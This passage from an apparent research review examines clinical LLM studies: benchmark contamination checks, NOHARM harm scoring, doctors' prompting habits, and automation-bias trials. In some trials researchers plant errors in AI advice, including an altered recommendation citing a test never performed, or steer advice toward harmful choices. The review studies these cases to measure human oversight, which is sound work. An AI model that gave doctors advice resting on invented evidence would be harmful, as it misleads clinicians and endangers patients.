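Brodeur and colleagues also reused five primary care questions that 553 doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants had answered in an earlier study. For each question, the clinicians and models estimated the probability of a disease before and after a test. o1-preview did about as well as GPT-4 overall and much better than GPT-4 or the clinicians on one question, about the heart's blood supply. The clinicians' estimates varied far more than either model's. Completeness probably inflates the rubric scores, but it cannot explain these results, because the answers were just numbers.

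### Cases in the training data

A model that read a case and its answer during training can repeat the answer without working it out. This does not affect GPT-4's 92%, because nobody had published the six cases. But the trial's supplement, published with the article in October 2024, prints one of the six with its rubric and a high-scoring answer, and newer models could have trained on this material. o1-preview could not have, because its training data ended in October 2023.

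The hospital puzzles in the *New England Journal of Medicine* are public. To check for memorisation, Brodeur and colleagues compared o1-preview's accuracy on cases published before and after its training data ended. The model listed the right diagnosis in 79.8% of the earlier cases and 73.5% of the later ones, a difference that was not statistically significant. Those percentages fit 87 of 109 earlier cases and 25 of 34 later ones, and with so few later cases the check is weak. By a rough calculation, the results are compatible with anything from no drop to a drop of more than 20 points.

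The emergency records are better evidence because they are confidential. Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), in *First, do NOHARM*, whose 2026 version tests models on advice to primary care doctors, dealt with the problem by publishing 30% of their cases and keeping the rest private. To simulate cheating, they gave Gemini 3.5 Flash the published cases and answers in its prompt and retrained a small medical model, MedGemma, on them. Both models scored almost perfectly on the published cases but not on the private ones. None of the other models they tested showed that gap.

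### Finding the facts

Hager, Jungmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation and mitigation of the limitations of large language models*, measured how a model performs when it has to decide which facts to ask for. They used the records of 2,400 emergency patients with abdominal pain who turned out to have appendicitis, pancreatitis, cholecystitis (an inflamed gallbladder) or diverticulitis (inflamed pouches in the bowel wall). In one version, the model received all the information at once. In the other, it saw only the patient's account of the illness and had to request the physical examination, blood tests and scans until it was ready to give a diagnosis.

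The models were Llama 2, which Meta released in 2023, and others built on it. The rules on the patient data barred the researchers from sending it to OpenAI or Google, so they could not test GPT-4. Three models could do both versions, and when they had to ask for information instead of being given all of it, their accuracy fell from 59% to 46%, from 68% to 55% and from 65% to 54%. Even with full information, the models were 16 to 25 percentage points less accurate than the four hospital doctors who read 80 of the same cases.

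Hager and colleagues found that one model, OASST, requested pancreatic enzymes, the standard blood test for pancreatitis, for only 56.5% of patients with the condition, and diagnosed 44.1% of them. The models also struggled to interpret test results. Given a laboratory value and its normal range, Llama 2 Chat recognised only 26.5% of low values as low. Small changes in wording also affected accuracy. Asking for the "main diagnosis" instead of the "final diagnosis" raised one model's accuracy on diverticulitis by 7 percentage points and lowered another's on cholecystitis by 10.6.

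Those figures are out of date, since current models are far better than Llama 2. But a model that has to collect the facts itself can still go wrong by failing to ask for one, and testing it on complete vignettes doesn't measure that kind of error.

Newer models have the same weakness in a milder form. In 2026, Arya Rao and colleagues tested 21 of them. Mass General Brigham's *AI Remains Lacking in Clinical Reasoning Abilities* reports that the chatbots are getting better at diagnosis when they have comprehensive information, but still underperform at producing a differential diagnosis when information is lacking. The study also introduced PrIME-LLM, a score that combines accuracy in five areas of clinical reasoning, including differential diagnosis and the choice of tests. HealthDay's *Large language models perform poorly for differential diagnosis* (2026) also reports high accuracy on the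 final diagnosis and lower accuracy on the list of possible diagnoses.

This seems to conflict with the emergency cases, where o1's lead was largest at triage, when the record held the least information. But o1 also did its worst at triage, and it led because the doctors did even worse. Between triage and admission, o1 gained 14.5 points and the two doctors gained 23.6 and 19.7. A model can do poorly with little information and still beat a doctor who has only the same text. A doctor in the emergency department can also see the patient and ask questions.

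### Changing a judgement when a new fact arrives

Diagnosis also requires revising an opinion as results come in. Medical schools have long tested this with script concordance questions. Each one describes a patient, suggests a diagnosis or treatment, adds a new fact and asks how that fact should change the judgement. Suppose a doctor suspects a clot in the lung in a patient with chest pain, then learns that the pain eases when the patient leans forward. The question is whether this makes a clot more likely, less likely or neither. Marks depend on how a panel of experts answered the same question.

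In *Do Language Models Think Like Doctors?*, McCoy and colleagues assembled 750 such questions from ten sets of medical examinations, nine of which had never been public. They compared four models with 1,070 students, 193 residents and 300 attendings. GPT-4o scored highest of the models at 63.6%, followed by Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 58.8%, o1-preview at 58.5% and Gemini 1.5 Pro at 54.4%. The models matched or beat the students on several of the examinations but did not reach the level of senior residents or attendings.

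o1-preview makes the most telling comparison. It scored 97% on Goh and colleagues' six cases, higher than GPT-4, and then came in below GPT-4o here. A doctor who reads only the first result would expect it to be an excellent partner for working through a case one finding at a time, and the second result gives little support for that.

McCoy blames the models' weak clinical reasoning on how they misjudge uncertainty. According to ICT&health's *Study: AI falls short in clinical reasoning despite exam success*, he found that advanced models give too much weight to trivial details and fail to update their conclusions when patient information changes. Some of the training meant to make models more helpful had made them more overconfident. The journal version appeared in *NEJM AI* in 2025, according to PC Med Project's *Do LLMs Reason as Well as Attending Physicians?*. The four models in the preprint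 all date from 2024, so newer ones may do better.

The test is scored against experts' answers, so it measures agreement with experienced doctors, and a model can lose marks for a defensible answer.

### Advice that could harm a patient

An average score treats harmless and dangerous errors alike unless the graders weight them differently. NOHARM, a benchmark by Wu and colleagues, focuses on harm. Its 100 basic cases come from questions that primary care doctors at Stanford sent to specialists in 2023 and 2024. The researchers changed details that could identify patients and sometimes added missing information. The model has to say what the doctor should do, so NOHARM mostly tests management, although it also covers ordering diagnostic tests.

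The researchers collected 4,249 possible actions across the cases, and three doctors rated each one from 1 (severely harmful to do) to 9 (severely harmful to leave out). A severe error means recommending an action that all three rated 1 or omitting one that all three rated 9. An automatic LLM-based grader compared each model's answer with the rated actions. It agreed with doctors about as well as the doctors agreed with each other.

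In one case, a woman with advanced melanoma had a severe reaction to an infusion of the cancer drug nivolumab, with unstable blood pressure and bluish skin. Her next dose was two weeks away and she wanted to continue. GPT-5.5 advised holding the dose, contacting her oncologist and sending her urgently to an allergy specialist. Gemini 2.5 Pro, an older model, advised going ahead with a slower infusion and drugs to prevent a reaction.

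Wu and colleagues' main analysis covers 20 LLMs and four retrieval-augmented tools made for clinicians. Between 2.9% and 24.6% of cases contained a potentially severe error, depending on the system, and the clinical tools had the lowest rates. A doctor who did nothing would have made a potentially severe error in 37% of cases. The worst system's rate was about a third lower than that, and the best system's was more than nine tenths lower. But inaction is a low standard, and the usual alternative to a chatbot is a doctor, so Wu and colleagues also ran a randomised study with 101 doctors.

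More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions of things specialists thought the patient needed, which complicates the complaint that models score well merely by being complete. Some of these omissions may not be real, because the automatic grader often counted an action as missing when the answer only implied it. Many of the omitted actions were counselling and follow-up, which may not seem part of the question, even to a doctor. Asking for a complete plan raised the scores of general-purpose models and lowered those of the clinical tools. When Wu and colleagues penalised long answers, the ranking barely changed.

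The list of possible actions may also be incomplete, because eight LLMs generated it and doctors then checked and rated it. If none of the eight generated a necessary step, a model that missed it would probably not lose points.

The specialists picked ten changes to each case that should not affect the advice, such as an extra past illness. Every model's performance fell on the altered cases, but the clinical tools' fell less. The size of the fall is hard to interpret because the paper charts each model's worst score as the number of changes grows. The worst score can't rise as attempts are added, and a model's answers vary between runs, so some of the decline would appear even if the changes had no effect.

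Nearly all these scores come from tests in which a program sends the case and collects the reply. Wu and colleagues also had people enter the 100 basic cases by hand into several clinical products, which is closer to what a doctor does. Every product with both results scored lower when the cases were entered by hand. The two rounds of testing overlapped only partly, in April to June 2026, so updates to the products may explain some of the difference.

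## How do doctors question a chatbot, and which of its answers do they use?

In the 2023 diagnosis trial, doctors typed whatever they liked into GPT-4. A doctor might ask a question too narrow to bring up the right answer, or might read the right answer and leave it out of their own.

### What doctors type

Goh, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial*, published excerpts from chats in which doctors were choosing treatment for a heart attack. One doctor asked GPT-4, "Are ACE inhibitors used in an acute NSTEMI?" (ACE inhibitors are blood pressure drugs, and an NSTEMI is a common type of heart attack.) The question included no details about the patient, so the reply could only be about ACE inhibitors in general. Another doctor described a 65-year-old with high blood pressure, worsening chest pain, a raised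 blood marker of heart damage and changes on the heart tracing, but no sign of heart failure, and asked which of the listed treatments would help most. This gave GPT-4 enough information to compare the treatments for that patient.

One doctor asked the chatbot why its answer had left out a class of heart drugs. Another stated a belief about the drug nifedipine and asked whether it was correct, a phrasing that can encourage the chatbot to agree. Doctors in the trial of Google's AMIE had noticed the same risk in their own follow-up questions.

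In *A typology of physician input approaches to using AI chatbots*, Siden, Kerman and colleagues (2025) sorted doctors' inputs by how much of the case each contained. They interviewed 22 US doctors in mid-2024, after each had worked through three practice cases with GPT-4. Nine doctors tried more than one approach, so the counts for each approach add up to more than 22.

| Approach | What the doctor enters | Doctors who used it | Reasons they gave |
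|---|---|---|---|
| Copy-paster | The whole case | 15 | Least effort; a fuller list of possibilities |
| Selective copy-paster | Chosen passages | 6 | To focus the answer; worry about overwhelming the chatbot |
| Summarizer | A summary in the doctor's own words | 4 | To leave out irrelevant detail; to keep thinking |
| Searcher | A question of one sentence at most | 7 | Habit from search engines; a short answer to a specific point |

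Some newcomers discovered only during the session that they could paste in a long text. One doctor who wrote summaries said, "I don't want to feel like I'm outsourcing all of my thinking." But a doctor who tried both methods found that the chatbot picked up details from the full text that the summary had glossed over.

Doctors then coded the chat logs from the two GPT-4 trials in the same way, covering 95 diagnosis cases and 158 management cases. Pasting in the whole case and searching were the most common approaches in both trials. On four of the six diagnosis cases, one or two doctors never opened the chatbot, and on each of the five management cases, two to five didn't use it.

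The two invented consultations below show how these habits can affect a diagnosis. Both involve the 76-year-old man from the diagnosis trial, whose back, buttock and calf pain began days after doctors widened a coronary artery and gave him heparin. The likely diagnosis is cholesterol embolism.

In one exchange, the doctor already suspects bleeding behind the abdomen and types "can heparin cause back pain". The chatbot replies, correctly, that heparin can cause bleeding there, that this bleeding can cause back pain, and that a scan would show it. The doctor enters bleeding as the final diagnosis and orders the scan. Cholesterol embolism never comes up, because the question doesn't mention the catheter.

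In the other example, the doctor pastes in the whole case and asks for the likely diagnoses. The chatbot lists six, with cholesterol embolism first because of the recent procedure, and recommends kidney tests, a white cell count and a check of the skin on the feet. The doctor knows bleeding and a narrowed spinal canal well but hasn't thought about cholesterol embolism since medical school, and enters it in the third box of the grid. The doctor adds the kidney tests to the plan but not the skin check, and the final diagnosis is still bleeding.

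Both doctors get the same mark for the final diagnosis. Comparing their final answers would show almost no difference between them, despite the large difference in the first lines they typed.

### Short conversations

On *MedArena* (2026), clinicians put their own questions to several models and choose the answer they prefer. Only about 20% of these conversations went beyond one exchange. The share could be higher in practice, because some of these clinicians may have come to compare models rather than work through a problem.

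*Towards Accurate Differential Diagnosis with Large Language Models*, the preprint of the AMIE trial, reports that doctors asked a median of two questions per case, typically ten words long. AMIE already had the text of the case, so these were not search queries. The upper quartile of question length was 12 words and 63 characters, exactly the length of the interface's suggested opening question, so many doctors probably sent the suggestion unchanged. AMIE's replies averaged 238 words.

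Doctors who had AMIE used other tools in fewer than 5% of tasks, although they were free to use them. So when AMIE suggested an unfamiliar disease, the doctor usually judged it from memory or by asking AMIE again. Doctors without AMIE used UpToDate in 34% of tasks, Google in 30% and the research database PubMed in 22%. One of the five doctors interviewed afterwards said that search worked well when they already had a good idea of the possible diagnoses. When they were stuck, the doctor said, searching for infectious causes of headache helped little, but AMIE suggested conditions worth considering.

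### GPT-5.4 and 101 generalists

The largest study of what doctors do with a chatbot's advice is the randomised trial that Wu and colleagues ran alongside their NOHARM benchmark in April 2026. They recruited 105 US doctors through social media and hospital mailing lists and analysed 101, excluding two who didn't finish and two whose average time per case was implausible (under a minute for one, over 28 minutes for the other). All were attendings, mostly in internal medicine (46), family medicine (32) and emergency medicine (21). Eighteen used AI daily and only two had never used it, so the group had much more experience with AI than the doctors in the 2023 diagnosis trial.

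Each doctor wrote a free-text assessment and plan for six of the benchmark's 100 basic cases, two under each of three conditions. In the conventional condition they could use search and medical references but no AI. In the AI-assisted condition they had a chat window with GPT-5.4, which at the time scored highest of the models when prompted for a complete but concise plan. In the "any resource" condition they could use whatever they liked, including commercial AI products for clinicians. The order varied by doctor. The doctors wrote 606 plans, 202 per condition.

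The automatic grader that had scored the models also scored the doctors. The score combines precision (the share of the doctor's recommendations that were appropriate) with recall (the share of the actions specialists thought appropriate that the doctor included), and both give more weight to serious items. An action has a weight of 24 if leaving it out would cause severe harm, 8 if the harm would be moderate and 1 if it would be mild.

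Consider an invented case with one severe, two moderate and four mild items, whose weights total 44. If nothing in the plan is inappropriate, a doctor who names the severe item, one moderate item and one mild item covers 33 of the 44 and gets a combined score of 86%. Naming everything except the severe item scores 63%, while naming everything except the four mild items scores 95%.

Doctors scored higher in both conditions that allowed AI than in the conventional one, though Wu and colleagues call the gain modest. Doctors with AI still scored below the leading models working alone.

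The transcripts cover 222 cases in which a doctor sent GPT-5.4 at least one message, and they come from 72 of the 101 doctors. The other 29 apparently never wrote to it, even though each had two cases with the chat window provided. When the researchers regrouped the plans by whether the doctor had used an AI tool, the gap between users and non-users was wider than the gap between conditions. But doctors who use the tool may be more skilled or more diligent, or may have had cases that suited it better, and Wu and colleagues warn against reading that comparison as cause and effect.

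Having every doctor work under all three conditions may also have biased the results. A doctor who has just read a thorough GPT-5.4 plan may write a more thorough plan for the next case without it, which would raise scores in the conventional condition and make GPT-5.4's benefit look smaller. The researchers varied the order of the conditions and adjusted for it, which spreads this effect across conditions but doesn't remove it.

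Doctors sent an average of 1.8 messages per case, ranging from one to nine. The number of messages did not predict the score (correlation −0.08, which could easily be chance). Longer conversations may still help, since doctors who are struggling probably send more messages, which would hide a benefit.

The transcripts also contain the advice the doctors received, so the researchers could compare it with the doctors' plans. GPT-5.4 had often recommended appropriate steps that the doctors left out, and the doctors had included appropriate steps that GPT-5.4 had not mentioned. Wu and colleagues calculated that if each doctor had added all of the chatbot's recommendations, good and bad, to their own plan, the combined plans would have scored higher than both the doctors' own plans and the advice they had obtained from GPT-5.4.

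That calculation does not carry over to a final diagnosis. A management plan can include twenty sensible actions, so the only drawback of adding the chatbot's list to the doctor's is the inappropriate items that come with it. A final diagnosis requires a choice, and if the doctor thinks the patient is bleeding while the chatbot favours cholesterol embolism, combining their answers does not show which is right. The calculation applies better to the differential diagnosis, which can also include several entries.

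Doctors' habits probably carry over. The 1.8 messages per case are close to the median of two questions in the AMIE trial, and some doctors in the diagnosis trial also ignored the chatbot. Doctors also left out correct diagnoses that a model could supply. AMIE's own lists contained the correct disease in 21 more cases than the lists of the doctors who used it, even though most of those doctors' lists had room for another entry.

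### Chest pain, before and after advice

The chest-pain study, unlike the NOHARM trial, recorded what doctors thought before they saw the advice. Fifty doctors, recruited through Stanford University mailing lists, watched a video of an actor playing a retired patient who had felt oddly tired and short of breath after a walk that morning. The feeling had passed with rest, and the patient didn't think it was a big deal, but mentioned a father who had a heart attack in his early sixties. The doctors also saw the patient's heart tracing, which had subtle abnormalities. Half of the doctors saw a white man play the patient, and half saw a Black woman speak the same lines.

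The doctors answered four multiple-choice questions on triage, risk and treatment, and could use any reference except an LLM. After each answer, they got GPT-4's advice and could change it. For two questions, the researchers showed every doctor the same GPT-4 reply, generated in April 2023. For the two treatment questions, the doctors chatted with GPT-4 themselves. The excerpts above come from those chats.

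The correct triage decision was to give a full dose of aspirin and send the patient to the emergency department. Six of the 50 doctors chose this at first. Another 31 chose a daily baby aspirin and a stress test within two or three days, and 13 chose a baby aspirin and another appointment in a week. Some said they were reassured because the symptoms had gone, and some had apparently missed the changes on the ECG.

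After the advice, the average score rose from 47% to 65% among doctors who saw the white man and from 63% to 80% among those who saw the Black woman. Many of the gains were on triage. Across both groups, wrong answers fell by roughly two in five, from about 90 out of 200 to about 55.

Goh and colleagues conclude that doctors are willing to change a decision on a chatbot's advice, and their result does show that doctors don't always stick to their first answer. It is weaker evidence of how much the advice itself contributed, because no group reconsidered without it, as the search group in the AMIE trial did. The chest-pain doctors had already been allowed to search before their first answer, so a second look alone probably helped them less than it helped the AMIE search group, but it may have helped somewhat. A researcher also watched them do the task on a video call, which could have made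 them more willing to accept the chatbot's advice.

GPT-4 also had information that some of the doctors lacked. It could not read images at the time, so the researchers described the tracing to it in words, including an abnormality those doctors had missed. Goh and colleagues think this mattered little, because the patient's score on a standard scale of cardiac risk is "moderate" with or without the abnormality. That holds for the question about risk, but in triage, a doctor who learns from the chatbot that the tracing is abnormal has a new reason to send the patient to hospital, even if the risk is still rated moderate.

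When the researchers repeated the prompts in May 2024, ChatGPT sometimes recommended the stress test instead of the emergency department. Doctors who followed advice as readily as those in the study would sometimes have chosen the wrong answer.

### Why right answers go unused

Siden and colleagues found no approach to questioning the chatbot that was associated with a higher score, in either diagnosis or management. They had expected doctors who pasted in the whole case to score higher than those who typed short questions, as would be the case if search-engine habits explained the gap between assisted doctors and the model alone.

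That evidence is weaker than it sounds because doctors chose their approach case by case. They often searched when they had a rough answer and needed one fact, while some pasted in the whole case to get ideas. If doctors pasted the cases they found hardest, pasting could have helped them a good deal even though their scores were ordinary. The researchers also coded only what the doctors typed and did not check whether the replies contained the right answer.

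The search-habit explanation fits the AMIE and NOHARM trials less well. AMIE already had the case, so doctors could not weaken its answer by leaving out the history, yet they still did worse than it did. In the NOHARM transcripts, the recommendations missing from the doctors' answers had appeared on their screens. The searchers in the 2023 diagnosis trial may well have missed some good advice by asking narrow questions, but better questions alone would not have closed the gap. The same evidence counts against poor prompting skill, which *From Tool to Teammate* gives as the explanation discussed for that trial's result.

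A first diagnosis can be hard to give up, as doctors in the AMIE trial said of their own lists. In the German interviews reported in *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning*, trainee general practitioners typically worked out their own diagnoses first and then used the model to check them. One said, "So I let myself be inspired, but I don't let myself be persuaded." Doctors in the chest-pain study also gave their own answers before they saw any advice, but they changed many of them afterward.

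Whether doctors use a chatbot's answer may depend on the kind of change it calls for. Switching to another multiple-choice option takes one click, and GPT-4's triage advice was a single clear instruction that matched the guidelines. Giving up a diagnosis in the reflection grid means rewriting the findings for and against it under a time limit.

Experience may also affect whether doctors use an AI's answers. *A randomized crossover study of cardiologist reporting of severe aortic stenosis* tested an AI system, not a chatbot, that identified every severe case of a narrowed heart valve from ultrasound measurements. The cardiologists missed or misclassified 20.6% of the severe cases without the system, and their reporting hardly changed when they had it. The most experienced cardiologists changed their reporting least. The cardiologists had long-standing habits for this task, whereas the chest-pain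 doctors were generalists, many of them perhaps less confident.

Overconfidence is a popular explanation for why doctors don't use more of a chatbot's advice, but it has little direct support. *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care* points out that the 2023 diagnosis trial did not identify it as the cause of the small benefit. To test it, researchers would have to record how sure doctors were before they saw the advice, then check whether the surest ones used it least. The interviews show that doctors judge the chatbot against what they already know, which they could do without being overconfident.

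Kerman, Siden and colleagues (2026), in *I Double Checked It with My Own Knowledge*, analysed 22 interviews, apparently the same ones that produced the four approaches in the table, and described the doctor's role as "physician as filter". Doctors used their own knowledge and experience to decide what was relevant in a reply, and trusted it less when it gave no references. This works well for catching nonsense but badly for the suggestions that would help most, because doctors are least able to judge a disease they had not thought of. The invented doctor who put cholesterol embolism in the third box was filtering this way. This explanation seems to fit the evidence better than the others. It accounts for advice that doctors read and did not use, and for the chest-pain result, where a doctor who was reminded of the usual advice on suspected heart attacks could recognise it as right. However,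 it rests on what doctors said about themselves, and nobody has compared their accounts line by line with what they did.

Lack of time is the most plausible explanation, but also the hardest to confirm. In the AMIE trial, three 238-word replies would take about three minutes to read at an ordinary pace, and the doctors spent 7.3 minutes on the whole revision. In the 2023 diagnosis trial, many doctors ran out of time before the last case, but Goh and colleagues had told them to put quality ahead of finishing. Some of the interviewed doctors found GPT-4's replies too long to be very useful.

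Time pressure probably explains some skimming, but it doesn't explain why doctors would spend the time they had on their own reasoning when the chatbot had already written an answer. Pasting in the case and copying out the reply is quicker than reasoning through the grid, so a hurried doctor would have good reason to do it. Yet doctors given the chatbot were not clearly faster than control doctors in that trial, and they were slower in the management trial.

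Doctors may also hold back from using a chatbot because they worry that colleagues will think less of them. In *Peer perceptions of clinicians using generative AI in medical decision-making*, Yang, Dai and colleagues asked 276 clinicians to rate a fictional doctor's skill from 1 to 7. The average was 5.93 when the doctor used no generative AI and 3.79 when the doctor relied on it as the main tool for decisions. Ratings fell less, but still fell, when the doctor was described as using it to check their own decisions. Colleagues in a trial don't see which answers a doctor copied, so reputation can explain little of the trial results directly, but it could explain why so many doctors have learned to think first and consult the chatbot afterwards.

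Doctors may have followed some of the advice that was counted as unused. Wu and colleagues caution that their strict grader often counted an implied action as missing. That applies to the doctors' plans as well as the models' answers, and doctors are used to writing for colleagues who fill in obvious steps.

The woman with melanoma who reacted badly to nivolumab shows how this could happen. GPT-5.5's plan for her also included blood tests and a list of symptoms for which she should go to the emergency department. Suppose a doctor writes only "Hold nivolumab, discuss with oncology, urgent allergy referral." Most doctors would tell this patient when to come back, and many would expect the oncologist to order the blood tests. But if the specialists had rated the blood tests and the list of symptoms as appropriate, the grader would record two omissions.

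Even the doctors who left out the warning symptoms had been told to write everything down, in instructions nearly identical to the prompt that asked the models for a complete plan. The scoring also weights items by the specialists' ratings, so forgetting a mildly important item lowers a doctor's score very little, while leaving an item with a severe rating implied would lower it a lot.

Strict grading also affects the trial's measured benefit. If a chatbot's list reminds a doctor to write down advice they would have given the patient anyway, the plan scores higher but the patient gets the same care. Some of the gain from assistance may therefore come from doctors writing up their plans more fully. Wu and colleagues' count of omitted recommendations is best read as an upper limit on how many of the chatbot's recommendations doctors wasted.

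## Do doctors notice when the chatbot is wrong?

Doctors can accept some of a chatbot's bad advice even while ignoring much of its good advice. In a 2025 trial, Ihsan Qazi of Lahore University of Management Sciences in Pakistan and his colleagues planted errors in a chatbot's recommendations. All 44 doctors had taken a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to judge a model's output, but their scores still dropped when the recommendations were wrong.

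### Errors in three cases out of six

The trial ran from June to August 2025, and *NEJM AI* published it in 2026. According to its preprint, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six vignettes. They could choose whether to read GPT-4o's recommendation for each case, and they could also use ordinary references. Half of the doctors had unaltered recommendations, while the researchers inserted errors into three of the six for the other half.

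In *When you work with intelligent machines, who gets to name the diagnosis*, Azra Bihorac (2026), a physician who teaches AI in medicine, describes one of these errors, using a vignette from the trial's supplement. A 55-year-old woman has trouble swallowing, drooping eyelids and weakness that gets worse during the day. Her blood contains antibodies associated with myasthenia gravis, a disease in which the immune system disrupts signals from nerves to muscles. The altered recommendation said she had amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a fatal disease of the nerve cells that control movement, and cited an electromyogram, a recording of the muscles' electrical activity, that the doctors had never received.

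A doctor who compared that recommendation with the vignette had two reasons to reject it, the antibodies and the missing test. The errors were subtle, but the researchers intended trained doctors to be able to identify them, according to *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, ClinicalTrials.Veeva's copy of the trial's registry entry.

Three graders, who did not know which doctors had received the errors, scored the doctors with a rubric much like the one in Goh and colleagues' trial. Doctors with unaltered advice averaged 84.9% and doctors with altered advice 73.3%. The adjusted difference was 14.0 percentage points (interval 8.3 to 19.7 in the preprint). The top diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with unaltered advice and 76.1% with altered advice, an adjusted difference of 18.3 points (10.0 to 26.6).

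Those averages understate the effect of a wrong recommendation, because half of the cases in the altered group had correct advice. If the errors hurt only the three cases that contained them, an average loss of 14 percentage points across six cases means an average loss of 28 on those three. On Goh and colleagues' 19-point scale, that would be more than 5 points per case. The final diagnosis is worth only 2 points, so the errors probably also affected which candidates the doctors listed and which findings they thought relevant. Under the same assumption, doctors would have gotten the top diagnosis right in roughly 62% of the altered cases, compared with 90.5% in the other group.

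The errors also affected some doctors much more than others. The standard deviation, which measures how widely scores are spread, was 30.5 points with altered advice and 19.7 without. It would have been only about 23 with altered advice if every doctor had lost the same number of points on the three altered cases, so some must have lost most of their marks on those cases while others lost few.

Reading the recommendations was optional, and NEJM Clinician, a digest of research for doctors, reports that about 70% of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT. If the errors lowered scores only among those doctors, they lost about 40 points on each altered case. This estimate is rough because it assumes the errors didn't affect scores on the other three cases, but a doctor who caught one error may have stopped trusting the correct advice too.

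### No group without a chatbot

Both groups in the trial had access to recommendations, so the 14 points measure the gap between wrong and right advice. The trial can't show whether wrong advice is worse than none. If these doctors would have scored 73% without a chatbot, the errors only cancelled a benefit, but if they would have scored 80%, the errors did harm. Bihorac points out that the trial also can't show how much the AI course protected them, because everyone took it.

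Other experiments do include an unaided comparison. Bihorac describes a 2023 study led by Sarah Jabbour in which 457 US clinicians assessed patients with acute respiratory failure. When they saw predictions from a systematically biased AI model, which was not a chatbot, their accuracy fell 11.3 points below their unaided level. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review, describes a simulated study of 223 healthcare professionals in which correct AI advice greatly improved their decisions and incorrect advice pushed their accuracy below its starting level.

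The harm is harder to see when a tool makes its own mistakes. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* tested an AI tool that suggested diagnoses while doctors saw simulated patients. The tool ran in every consultation, but its suggestions were shown to some doctors and hidden from the others. The researchers then looked at the consultations in which the tool was wrong.

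When doctors could see the wrong suggestion, their own first diagnosis matched it in 29 of 51 consultations (56.9%), compared with 19 of 47 (40.4%) when they could not. The odds of a match were about twice as high when the suggestion was visible, but the confidence interval runs from 0.89 to 5.19, so chance could explain the difference. If the rate without the suggestion is a fair guide, doctors would have made about 21 of the 29 mistakes anyway, and the tool misled them in only about eight consultations.

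Doctors and AI tools often make the same mistakes on the same patients, so an experiment that counts every match between their errors as automation bias will overestimate that bias. The trial in Pakistan largely avoids this problem, since few doctors would choose ALS for a patient with myasthenia antibodies unless something had suggested it. But that also makes the errors it tested unusual. Models are most likely to be wrong when a case is difficult or its description is misleading, and a doctor may then find nothing in the text that contradicts the answer.

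Errors were also much more common in the trial than they would be in practice. Even the worst system that Wu and colleagues tested made potentially severe errors in only about a quarter of cases, while doctors in the altered group received errors in half of their cases. Such frequent errors might have made them more suspicious than a doctor who encounters a serious error every few weeks.

Hudes, in *Who pays physicians to catch AI medical errors?*, describes a 2026 preprint in which 225 physicians read cases of critically ill neurological patients with AI advice attached. When the researchers steered the advice towards a harmful choice, physicians made harmful decisions 49.4% of the time, compared with 2.0% without the steering. Only two of the 225 detected the manipulation. That count probably makes the physicians look more gullible than they were, because about half of the targeted decisions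 were not harmful, and a physician could reject advice as wrong without suspecting that someone had tampered with it.

### A wrong colleague

Colleagues' errors mislead doctors too, and a consultant who wrongly but confidently says a patient has ALS could mislead a junior doctor just as the altered recommendation did. The trial had no group that received the same errors from a person, so it can't show that machines mislead doctors more easily than people do.

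There is some evidence that doctors are no more sceptical of AI advice than of human advice. *Doctors Trust AI Consultation Advice as Much as Human Advice, Study Finds* (2026) reports a randomised study in which internal medicine faculty rated AI-generated consultation advice as highly as advice from a human specialist. They adopted the recommendations at nearly the same rate whichever source they believed the advice came from. The result concerns advice in general, so doctors might still be better at spotting a person's mistakes than a machine's.

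If a chatbot is one more fallible adviser, how much a doctor should defer to it depends on which of them is more accurate on this kind of case and whether they tend to be wrong about the same patients. The table combines these factors in invented sets of 100 cases. In each set, the more accurate party is wrong in 10 cases and the other in 30. Both are wrong in 3 cases when their errors rarely overlap, which is the number expected by chance, and in 9 when their errors mostly overlap.

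| More accurate | Errors | Only the model right | Only the doctor right | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Rarely overlap | 27 | 7 | 3 |
| Model | Mostly overlap | 21 | 1 | 9 |
| Doctor | Rarely overlap | 7 | 27 | 3 |
| Doctor | Mostly overlap | 1 | 21 | 9 |

*The model is more accurate than the doctor, and they rarely make the same errors.* A general practitioner sees a child with a rare inherited disease. The model's training data covers far more rare diseases than the doctor has studied, but the doctor can feel an enlarged liver that nobody mentioned in the chat. When only one of them is right, it is the model in 27 of 34 cases. The doctor should take the model's suggestion seriously and examine the child again before accepting it.

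*The model is more accurate and errors mostly overlap.* An internist and a chatbot both work from a note that says "indigestion after meals", but the patient has heart disease. If they disagreed, the internist should almost always defer to the chatbot, because when only one of them is right, it is the chatbot in 21 of 22 cases. The danger here is that they agree on a wrong answer. If they always give the same wrong answer when both are wrong, an answer they share is wrong about 1 time in 9, compared with 1 in 22 when their errors rarely overlap. An electrocardiogram would help the internist more than another exchange with the chatbot.

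Sometimes the doctor is more accurate than the chatbot, but the two rarely make the same mistakes. For example, a dermatologist may examine a rash that the chatbot knows only from a description. The dermatologist should normally keep to their own diagnosis, but the chatbot can still help by pointing out something they overlooked, such as that one of the patient's medicines causes rashes like this one.

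*The doctor is more accurate, and the chatbot shares most of the doctor's errors.* A neurologist examines a patient with slight weakness in one hand, which could be a trapped nerve or early ALS. The chatbot misses nearly all the early ALS cases that the neurologist misses, as well as many that the neurologist would recognise. In 100 cases, it would give the right answer once when the neurologist was wrong, and a wrong answer 21 times when the neurologist was right. An electrical test of the nerves would be a better use of the time.

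Some of what the trial measured may be reasonable trust. The comparison group scored 84.9% with the help of GPT-4o's unaltered recommendations, so a doctor who had learned to rely on the model would have good reason to keep doing so. The researchers made half of the advice wrong for the other group without telling the doctors, and a doctor who kept relying on it would do badly.

That defence doesn't apply to the case of the woman with myasthenia gravis. The evidence against ALS was in the vignette, and a doctor who trusts an adviser should still notice when the adviser cites a test that nobody performed. The invented test may even have made the advice more convincing. Chanda and colleagues found that doctors kept their correct answers 92% of the time when wrong advice had no supporting citation, but only 35% of the time when it had one.

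The comparison with a colleague also has limits. Doctors usually know something about a colleague's strengths, and Bihorac describes asking a resident who proposes ALS which finding suggested it and how they interpret the drooping eyelids. Doctors rarely know how accurate a chatbot is on a particular kind of case, so they can't easily tell which row of the table applies. A flaw in a popular model can also produce the same wrong answer in every hospital that uses it, whereas a colleague's blind spot affects that colleague's own patients.

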